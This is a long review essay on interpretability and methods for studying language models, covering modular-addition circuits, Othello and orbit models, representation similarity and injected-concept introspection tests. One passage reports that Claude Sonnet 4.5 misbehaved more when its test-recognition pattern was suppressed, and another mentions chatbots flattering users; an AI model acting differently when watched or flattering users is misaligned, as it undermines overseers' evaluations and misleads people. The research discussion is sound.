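Both camps in interpretability study trained networks one at a time, which is slow. A theory of the transformer architecture could make this unnecessary if it also explained how transformers think. There is a simple argument that no theory of the architecture can explain that by itself.

### The gap

Engineers have trained transformers on English text, protein sequences, board game moves and the orbits of planets. The design is much the same each time, and so are its advantages, such as direct access to any earlier position. But the trained networks have learned very different things. One can continue a story, while another can only choose moves in a game. The design they share can't explain these differences, so an explanation of why it works can't by itself explain what a particular network has learned or how it reasons.

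This argument is sound but limited, because an architecture can still explain what a network cannot do. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) divide the evidence about language models into facts about the untrained model, such as its architecture, data and training objective, and facts about the trained one. Complexity theorists have used the first kind to derive limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. Some problems need many steps in sequence, and a transformer can solve them only if it writes out intermediate steps. These limits hold for every network with that architecture, whatever its weights. They rule out some ways a network might think, but they don't show which of the remaining ways it uses.

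Another reply is to consider the training data along with the architecture. If the two together determine what a network learns, nobody has to examine each network separately. Several experiments since 2023 bear on whether they do.

### Two ways to add, or one

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks with slightly different designs on the same data to add two numbers modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, and the other had fixed attention, so it always mixed its two inputs equally. Both learned to get every sum right. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard network adds angles on a clock, as Nanda and colleagues had found for addition modulo 113. The network with fixed attention seemed to use a different method, which Zhong and colleagues called the pizza.

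The pizza method also places the numbers around a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between the two numbers being added. For 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock, the angles are 210° and 240°, so the halfway point lies at 225°. Doubling that gives 450°, or three o'clock. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their halfway point lies at 45°, directly opposite 225° on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 on the clock has its halfway point on this line, so the network only has to determine which line the point is on, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

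Points near the centre are hard to place. On our clock, 7 + 8 and 5 + 10 both come to 3, but the halfway point is 0.97 from the centre for the first pair and only 0.26 for the second. For 1 and 7 it is exactly at the centre, as it is for 2 and 8, so the method can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. If a, b and c are the angles of the two numbers and a possible answer, the method gives that answer a score of

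|cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

The clock's scoring formula is the same but lacks the first factor. A network can make up for the weak pairs by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4%.

They also used the extra factor to tell the two methods apart. The score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were in the network with fixed attention, but not in the standard network. After they isolated a single circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

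Zhong and colleagues explain the difference by what each design does easily. The clock has to multiply numbers from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers can easily compute. When the researchers increased the strength of attention from one design's level to the other's, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did.

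If these networks use different algorithms, a theory of the data isn't enough either, because they all learned from the same data. But two later papers dispute that they do. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the clock and the pizza as versions of a single, more abstract method, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. The sum of 7 and 8 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so on our clock it must be 3, 7 or 11. It is also divisible by 3, so it must be 3, 6, 9 or 12. Only 3 is on both lists. They argue that networks do something similar but less exact. Each frequency picks out a group of likely answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

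Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, denying that the clock occurs in ordinary training. They examined the first hidden layer after attention in hundreds of networks, and in two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed clock network, two numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of units with the same frequency, just as in the pizza network. Together, these numbers give the halfway point of the pizza method. They also found that adding the waves for the two inputs fits the first hidden layer better than multiplying them, which casts some doubt on the multiplicative formulas that Nanda and colleagues gave for the hidden units.

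The two replies share their lead authors, so they are not independent, and they do not show that the networks are identical. Zhong and colleagues had measured how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs, and got 99% for one network and 33% for the other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found that a network that receives the two inputs side by side, instead of mixed together, needs four numbers where the others need two. They regard the simpler arrangement as a flattened version of the other.

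Whether there is one algorithm or several depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm, which Marr's levels don't specify. At a coarse level of description, the data seem to determine the general method, while the architecture determines the details. That would make the gap narrower than Zhong and colleagues thought, at least for this task.

### A board and an orbit

It is not always clear what a successful network has learned. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues described Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. As Millière and Buckner recount, researchers could nevertheless read the state of the board from the network's activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. When they changed the activity to encode a different colour for one square, the network predicted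 moves that would be legal on the altered board.

To represent something, a network must carry information about it in its activity and must use that information. A probe can show only the first, but these two results together meet both conditions. They suggest that Othello-GPT has a world model in a minimal sense, an internal structure that mirrors the relations between squares and that the network needs to succeed. The structure may not be tidy, since later work suggests that the network tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large number of local rules that sometimes conflict. There is also no evidence that the network plans by trying out future moves on its internal board.

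Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test. They reasoned that a network that has discovered the laws behind its data should rely on them when it learns something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in sequences of planetary positions. They used 10 million sequences, each from a different simulated solar system, and encoded each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. The predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact match.

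They then fine-tuned the network to give the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

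Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on networks trained on 20 million games of Othello, whose preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time or more. They made small tasks that gave each board position a random label, and fine-tuned the networks on a few examples. If a network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on this, and one with no such training scored 0.708. The trained one was worse at telling different positions apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. It tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves, so it seems to have learned only as much about the board as it needed to choose a legal move.

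This is consistent with the work on Othello-GPT. A network can use information about the board to choose moves without relying on it for an unrelated task. Poor results after fine-tuning prove only that the network didn't use the information, which may still be present.

The orbits have a more specific explanation. Kepler's laws predict the positions of planets well by treating their orbits as ellipses, without any law of force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a network's design can push it towards Kepler's solution or Newton's. They first noticed that the codes for the 7,000 tokens start out random, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Vafa and colleagues' network had learned this only roughly, and a network that can't measure distance accurately can't calculate a force that depends on it.

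Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers actual coordinates, with some random noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could take into account, and used linear probes to test what it encoded:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
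| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time between them is short, but they are too few to trace out an ellipse. The networks that could use more positions made better predictions, so someone who chose a network by its accuracy would have picked Kepler's solution.

This partly answers the gap argument, because a design choice predicted what kind of physics a network would learn. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, and they knew to look for forces in the activity. Someone studying an unfamiliar system would know neither. Their probes also showed only that the force was encoded, not that the network used it.

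### Two networks that draw the same skull

The networks in the orbit experiments made somewhat different predictions, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks with the same architecture and effectively identical outputs. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and gives its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture, in this case a skull.

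One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and a program varied the networks behind them to produce the next generation. The site set no target, so visitors could follow whatever looked interesting. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the resulting network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took the same architecture with new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the picture, which it did.

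Because the only input is a position, one can also draw the activity of every hidden unit as a picture. In the bred network, the left and right halves of these pictures match from the early layers onward, and different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the hidden units' pictures are disorderly, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing any weight distorts the output image in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing several times in separate places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

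No test of the outputs could tell these networks apart. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table, to show that behaving intelligently doesn't guarantee intelligence. Millière and Buckner point out that language models can't work like that, since they produce new text and have a limited capacity to memorise. The two skull networks support a similar point without needing such a table. The difference between them also has practical effects, because the bred network is much easier to adapt to produce a slightly different skull.

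The comparison favours the bred network because the architecture was originally its own and because visitors may have tended to keep pictures that varied in sensible ways. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the trained network's disorder depended on which directions in its activity they examined, but it remained when they examined others. They don't claim that gradient descent must always produce this disorder.

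It is less clear how much of this happens in language models. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers all three times it was asked, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 is an old model, and a wrong answer doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, uses the same feature to add 6 and 9 in a sum and in a journal citation. But newer evidence partly supports Kumar and colleagues. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) found that a model may learn separate representations of one concept when it meets the concept in different forms, such as English and Swahili. Small models at first learned several languages almost entirely separately.

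### Would a theory of the data help?

Researchers may not need to look inside each network if larger and better ones differ less. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve. If so, good performance would be evidence of what a network contains.

But Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that this finding depends on how one measures similarity. Suppose, for example, that one network places "dog", "wolf" and "car" at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 3. The networks match if we compare only which word is nearest to each of the others, but not if we compare distances, because "car" is nine times as far from "wolf" as "dog" is in the first network and only twice as far in the second. Neither measure shows how the networks use these positions. The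 two skull networks would look identical if we compared their final outputs.

If networks do converge, it is probably because their data have a structure that any good predictor must capture. A theory of the data could then explain what a theory of the architecture does not. Kelly begins such a theory with a law that W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, stated in 1956. According to Ashby, a system can cope with only as much variety in its surroundings as it can match internally. Human language contains an enormous number of distinctions, so a network that predicts it well must be able to represent an enormous number of them.

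Kelly accepts that this sets a minimum and doesn't determine what form the representations take. Even the minimum is not very informative, since Block's giant table would meet it too.

The experiments suggest that a better theory of the data could identify which descriptions of the data are good enough for prediction. For planets there are at least two, ellipses and forces, and the orbits themselves don't favour either. Which one the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. For the skull, the architecture and the data together didn't determine the network's internal organisation, which also depended on how the network had come about. So a theory of the data might produce a list of candidates, but choosing between them would also require a theory of the architecture and of training. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will eventually combine all three.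 Until a theory does, researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which candidate it contains.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Some sceptics make the opposite mistake and argue from how a network was trained that it cannot think. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument is that language models learn by predicting the next token, so that is all they do, and they therefore can't reason. This ignores the later stages of a chatbot's training. It also describes the training rather than the resulting system, a mistake Kelly found in talk of "pattern matching". Liu and colleagues trained their networks only to predict a planet's next position, yet some networks came to encode ellipses and others forces.

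A network can also predict something well without understanding it. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly but gave absurd answers about gravity.

Some arguments from training or architecture are sound. For example, there are proofs that limit what a transformer can compute in one pass. But it is a fallacy to assume that next-token prediction rules out reasoning without showing that it does. Showing that language models do reason requires a definition of reasoning and evidence from trained networks.

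Definitions of reasoning vary. Some philosophical accounts require a reasoner to regard the premises as justifying the conclusion. This seems to require beliefs, and whether language models have any is controversial. The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a less demanding distinction, between steps that depend on particular content and steps that follow a general procedure. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the particular words, while concluding Q from "P" and "if P then Q" works whatever P and Q are about.

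Transformers can learn general procedures in this sense. Millière and Buckner describe one that learned to work out the values of variables in short programs. If a program sets x to 5 and then y to x, for example, the network has to find that y is 5. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts, but it eventually learned a mechanism that follows the chain of assignments regardless of the names and values. Researchers confirmed this by intervening on the network.

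In one study, language models trained on ordinary text had a general circuit for judging syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model could override it when the logic conflicted with what is usually true. People are similarly more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. Nobody could have predicted this mixture of general reasoning and stored knowledge from the transformer design or from the models' training to predict text.

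### The missing description

Kelly claims that researchers haven't yet identified the right algorithmic description of language models, meaning an account that connects the training objective, the internal organisation and the behaviour, which is broader than a step-by-step procedure. Kelly considers three existing accounts and finds each incomplete. Treating the model as a predictor of sequences leaves out what happens inside. Treating it as a collection of circuits lists the parts without explaining how they work together. Treating it as something like a mind takes its abilities seriously, but doesn't connect them to a mechanism or easily explain why small changes in wording can make them disappear.

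A better theory would have to explain why training on prediction leads to such rich representations and how local mechanisms combine to produce the behaviour of the whole model. It would also have to specify when a representation affects the output and explain why some abilities appear suddenly during training.

Kelly is probably right that nobody has such a theory. Researchers still disagree about how a small network adds two numbers modulo 59, although they know every correct answer and can inspect every weight. But Kelly assumes there is a single right description. A model that adds with one reusable circuit and judges syllogisms with a mixture of logic and general knowledge may need different descriptions for different tasks.

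Kelly's own proposal is that language models are "large-scale representational compression systems", meaning they compress the concepts and relations expressed in human writing as well as the text. Kelly offers this as a starting point that meets only some of the requirements. It seems too broad to serve as an algorithmic description. It would apply both to a model that stores a fact once for all languages and to one that stores it separately in English and Swahili, even though correcting the fact in English would also correct it in Swahili in the first model but not the second.

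## Methods for a science of artificial minds, to 2026

One of the accounts that Kelly found incomplete treats a language model as something like a mind. Researchers can study that idea without first deciding whether language models are conscious. To start a science, they only need "mind" to mean a set of internal states that carry information and guide behaviour. Othello-GPT fits this definition because its internal activity encodes the board and affects its choice of moves. A thermostat also fits, because its metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the heating on. The definition is broad, but it lets researchers investigate which states a system has, what those states carry information about, and how they affect what the system does.

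Philosophers call information access-conscious if a system can use it in reasoning and in directly controlling action and speech. They disagree about how access consciousness relates to subjective experience. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for accessible information inside Claude and take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

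Some people object to the word "mind" even so. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan warned in 2022 that words like "believes" and "knows" make it easy to assume that a language model resembles us more than it does. Other philosophers point out that a mind normally belongs to a subject that persists over time, and doubt that a language model contains any such subject. These are good reasons not to infer feelings or a self from the word "mind". But the experiments would have the same results if we said they studied "internal control states" instead.

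### Proposals for a science

In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a field called machine behaviour. They observed that the people studying how AI systems behave were mostly the engineers who had built them, and wanted biologists and social scientists to join in. They borrowed four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour. The questions, applied to a bird's song, are what mechanism produces it, how the bird acquired it, what function it serves and how it evolved.

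If a chatbot flatters its users, we can ask which internal states produce the flattery, which training data or human ratings instilled it, whom it benefits (perhaps a company whose users keep coming back), and how it spread from one model to the next. Rahwan and colleagues also wanted to study groups of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people, because a group may behave in ways that none of its members does alone. These were good questions, but researchers still needed methods for answering them.

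Ku and colleagues take methods from the study of people and sort them by Marr's levels. At the computational level, researchers compare a model's behaviour with its training objective or with an ideal solution. At the algorithmic level, they use methods that psychologists developed because they couldn't look inside their subjects, such as analysing errors or asking which things seem similar. At the implementation level, they record and alter the activity of units, as neuroscientists do.

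One of their examples uses the rules of probability. For any event A,

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7 and the chance of no rain at 0.4, the two judgements can't both be right, because they should sum to 1. Researchers asked GPT-4 for many such judgements and found that they broke the rules of probability in a consistent direction, much as people's do. When they asked about the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. Errors like these are useful because a perfect reasoner's answers would reveal little about how it reached them. However, as with Centaur's predictions of human choices, the resemblance isn't enough to show that GPT-4 judges probabilities the way we do.

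Prompting, which means giving a model text and observing its response, is the method that takes the fewest resources. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, think researchers undervalue it because they confuse prompt science with prompt engineering. Prompt engineering means looking for wording that works on a particular task, while prompt science means varying the wording to test a falsifiable claim, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics problems. Researchers discovered that effect by trying the words, and later trained models to reason at length before answering. Holtzman and Tan compare language models to an intelligent alien species, because playing cards with the aliens could teach us things we would miss by dissecting them.

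They also argue that prompting reveals abilities nobody knew to look for, while interpretability has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. There are exceptions, such as when Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Claude doesn't plan its rhymes and found that it does.

Holtzman and Tan are right that language models are convenient subjects, since researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model with a single word changed. But their claim that models don't suffer from observer effects is no longer safe to assume. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often after researchers subtracted the internal pattern associated with recognising a test. Prompting alone would probably not have uncovered this, which supports their broader view that the field needs both prompting and the study of models' internals.

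Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, wants a single science of brains and artificial networks that also draws on physics. One large difference for it to explain is how much language each learns from. A large language model trains on about ten trillion words, which would take a person some 240,000 years to read, while people encounter about 100 million. Ganguli suspects that part of the gap comes from how each is taught. Models learn to predict the next word in random sentences from the internet, whereas adults choose what to teach children first, and children run small experiments of their own. Researchers can test this idea by changing what a network sees and in what order.

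Ganguli also compares the brain's 20 watts with the tens of megawatts needed to train a language model, a difference in power of about six orders of magnitude. The difference in energy is smaller. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Three months of training at 20 megawatts uses about 43,000 megawatt-hours, or 12,000 times as much, and the resulting model can serve millions of people. The last difference is robustness. Changes to an image that people can't see still fool image classifiers, which suggests that these networks rely on different properties of the image from those we use.

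### Sorting the explanations

Researchers use so many methods that they can easily mistake different kinds of explanation for competing ones. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, classifies explanations by their level of organisation, their mode of analysis, the period they cover and how far they generalise. It applies the scheme to research on grokking and in-context learning.

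In-context learning shows why such a scheme is useful. One explanation is that induction heads continue patterns from earlier in the prompt. Another starts from the training objective. To predict text well, a model has to infer what kind of text it is reading, so if a prompt lists English words with their French translations, a good predictor should continue with French. Researchers often formalise this as Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs possible tasks by how well they fit the prompt. We might place the two explanations on the axes like this:

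| Axis | Induction heads | Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|
| Level of organisation | A few attention heads | The whole model |
| Mode of analysis | Altering the network and measuring the effect | Deriving what an ideal predictor would do |
| Time | Early training, when the heads form | The course of one prompt |
| Generality | Transformers that form such heads | Any system that predicts the same data well |

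Both explanations may be true, since induction heads could be part of how a transformer approximates the inference. Removing the heads would test the first explanation, but it wouldn't refute the second if the network could still infer the task by other means.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

The best example of a prediction made from the training objective is in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues. It predicted that language models would decode a shift cipher more accurately when the hidden sentence was a likely one. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "that" into "gung". Each coded letter has one correct reading, however likely the sentence is. But models learn in training which sentences are likely, and this should influence their answers whenever they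 decode the cipher unreliably.

Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. For two possible answers,

final odds = odds from the coded letters × odds from ordinary text

One test sentence was "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on", where most people would expect "thinking". Suppose a model's reading of the coded letters favours "thanking" by 4 to 1, but "thinking" is 20 times as likely as "thanking" in that position. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 for the wrong word, and a model that chose words at these odds would be right only 17% of the time. If the coded letters favoured "thanking" by 1,000 to 1, it would be right 98% of the time. Word probability should therefore strongly influence models that decode badly and have no effect on a perfect decoder.

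GPT-4 decoded the message correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an improbable sequence of words. Some of its wrong answers were well-known sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly do," which also fits the explanation. Holtzman and Tan mention that GPT-4 had more trouble writing in the cipher than decoding it. The same reasoning might explain this, since a coded message is a string of letters that almost never appears in ordinary text. It doesn't explain some other wrong answers, which were about decryption, apparently because the instructions had mentioned ciphers.

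OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was also trained to reason at length before answering, so it was a good test of whether the effect would survive a change in training. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was much better than GPT-4 overall, but the gap was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. This comparison is rough because the two figures may divide the sentences differently. The model also tended to use more tokens on improbable answers, which suggests that they were harder for it.

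Models have improved a great deal since o1, and these results don't show whether the effect persists in newer ones. If the explanation is right, the gap should shrink as decoding becomes more reliable, and vanish when a model writes a short program to do the decoding.

### How experiments go wrong

A model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Researchers can guard against this by writing new items, or by altering old ones so that a memorised answer would be wrong. The word "thanking" serves this purpose in the cipher sentence. The task can also be too familiar. Models make more errors on shifts that are rare in ordinary text, so someone who tested only the most common shift might wrongly conclude that a model can decode shift ciphers in general, a mistake that testing several shifts would reveal.

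Even a fresh test may measure the wrong thing. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues recorded a language model's activity while it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They reduced the activity for each sentence to one number and labelled the sentence by whether that number was high or low. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. It did fairly well, which seemed to show that it could monitor its own activity.

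Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, gave a version of the task to simple classifiers that saw only the codes for the words, before the network had processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model, so the model could have succeeded by noticing what the sentences were about. In another version, where the labels still depended on the model's activity but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always giving the more common label. Anyone who claims that a task requires looking inward should first check whether a system that can't look inward also succeeds.

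Comparisons between models and people can be unfair to either side, so researchers should give both the same preparation. Some researchers had concluded that people understand certain deeply nested sentences better than language models do. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions and practice but the models had not. When given a short prompt introducing the task, large models did better than the people.

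Researchers also shouldn't treat one bad result as proof that a model lacks an ability. Ku and colleagues use linguists' distinction between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what someone does on a given occasion). In one study, models chose between gambles almost perfectly rationally when they wrote out their reasoning, but erratically when they didn't. Human behaviour isn't always the right standard either, because a model that chose like a person would have done worse at the gambles. When asked to predict people's choices in the same study, models greatly overestimated how rational people are.

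Companies also replace and withdraw their models, sometimes before anyone else can repeat an experiment. Singh and colleagues couldn't rerun a well-known test of introspection on the original version of Claude because nobody outside Anthropic has access to it, so they used models with public weights instead. This is the best available control, but it leaves open whether the withdrawn model was different. Companies could help by keeping old weights and letting outside researchers run experiments on them.

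### Testing introspection with planted concepts

Psychologists often rely on people's reports of their own thoughts, but scholars disagree about what these reports are worth. Some think introspection is closely related to consciousness, and others call it an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions that correspond to nothing inside them, such as Claude's claim that it had carried the 1.

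Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by planting a state in the model, so that the right answer was known in advance. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to a layer while Claude was answering a different question:

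new activity = old activity + α × (pattern for "bread")

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts, and asked whether Claude detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as correct only if Claude reported the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from what it had just written.

Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injection in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A report was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial was poor evidence against one. In one failure, the injected word was "ocean", and Claude denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections often made the answers incoherent.

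Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made Claude say yes to everything, and found that they didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. Claude called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, Claude accepted the word as intended. This suggests that its answer depended on its earlier activity, not just on whether the word suited the text.

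By Lindsey's definition, an introspective report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must run through the network's internals rather than through words the network has already written. The report must also come from an internal representation of being in that state. For example, representing that one is thinking about love is different from having the word "love" ready to say. Lindsey gives only indirect evidence for this last condition and makes no claim about subjective experience.

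### What the follow-up experiments found

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 injected concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in the trials without an injection. But they rarely named the right concept, with success rates of at most 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it is.

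They also found that an injection can produce other strange reports. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often, so the researchers still think it detects them. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) warns that yes-or-no questions are a weak test, because an injection may make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

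Singh and colleagues asked whether models can distinguish an injection from an odd prompt. In some trials, they didn't alter the model's activity but began the prompt by telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "a change to the text" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The two models may therefore have been responding to anything unusual.

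*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how the detection works in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance, and these suppress other features that normally make the model answer no. The results also depended heavily on training:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
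| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The version without post-training reported injections about equally often whether or not there were any, so its high rate in the first column is not evidence that it could detect them. In a different model, whose developers had published every stage of training, the ability to detect injections appeared when training on pairs of better and worse answers began. Suppressing the internal direction associated with refusals greatly increased correct detection, perhaps because post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

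*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found internal components that affect whether a model reports a disturbance and where the model locates it. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model processes information about its own states before answering. Singh and colleagues would want more evidence. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passes some threshold. The program would reliably detect injections through an internal pathway without needing to represent its activity as its own.

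*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the most negative result. It tested whether models' reports could distinguish real interventions on several kinds of internal component from sham ones that changed nothing. The score was how often a report ranked a real intervention above a sham, where guessing gives 0.5. Over 78,000 measurements, the score was about 0.5007. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer distinguished real interventions from shams with a score of 0.647, so the model had some information about the interventions that its answer did not convey.

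*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap after planting what it calls a pain state in a model. The state changed the model's behavior, and researchers could still read it from the model's activity at the point where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

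Evidence from Claude is more favourable. Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of patterns that they call the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table showing how much small changes in one set of numbers affect another. Each pattern corresponds to a word the model is ready to use, whether or not it does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude can describe what is in the J-space when asked, and can change it on request, but is less able to report its other activity. This may be compatible with the negative results. People can report what they are planning to cook but not how their brain controls their posture, and many of the planted changes might be more like posture control.

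The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, see several close parallels with the human case. They also describe the limits of the comparison and propose further tests based on experiments with people.

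On 4 December, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviewed a year of this work and reran many of the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. I think the evidence supports the narrow claim that some models can sometimes detect that something unusual has happened in their processing, but the evidence that they can tell what happened is much weaker. Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers with access to the leading companies' models to show that those models are different.

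### The weights, the character or the conversation

These results raise the question of what has the ability. The weights are one candidate, since they stay the same from one conversation to the next and another laboratory can test an exact copy. But the same weights can produce many characters. Companies train their models to play a helpful assistant, and users can ask for other characters.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* varied the character while keeping the weights fixed. Gemma detected injections best when it answered as the assistant. It did less well when the researchers reversed or removed the roles in the conversation, but it still gave no false alarms. When they presented the exchange as a story or as a dialogue between Alice and Bob, it reported injections that hadn't happened. A finding about the assistant may therefore not hold for another character with the same weights.

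The content of a prompt can greatly change how well a model appears to introspect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a prompt with accurate information about introspection in language models raised one Qwen model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. But a document supporting the idea of introspection reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Researchers who tried only one prompt on each model could have concluded that either was better at introspection, depending on the prompts they chose.

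The choice of unit also determines what counts as a large sample. Running one prompt a thousand times on one model gives a precise result only for that prompt and model. A claim about the assistant character needs many prompts, and a claim about language models in general needs many models. To explain what happened in a particular conversation, researchers need its full record, including any instructions the user couldn't see.

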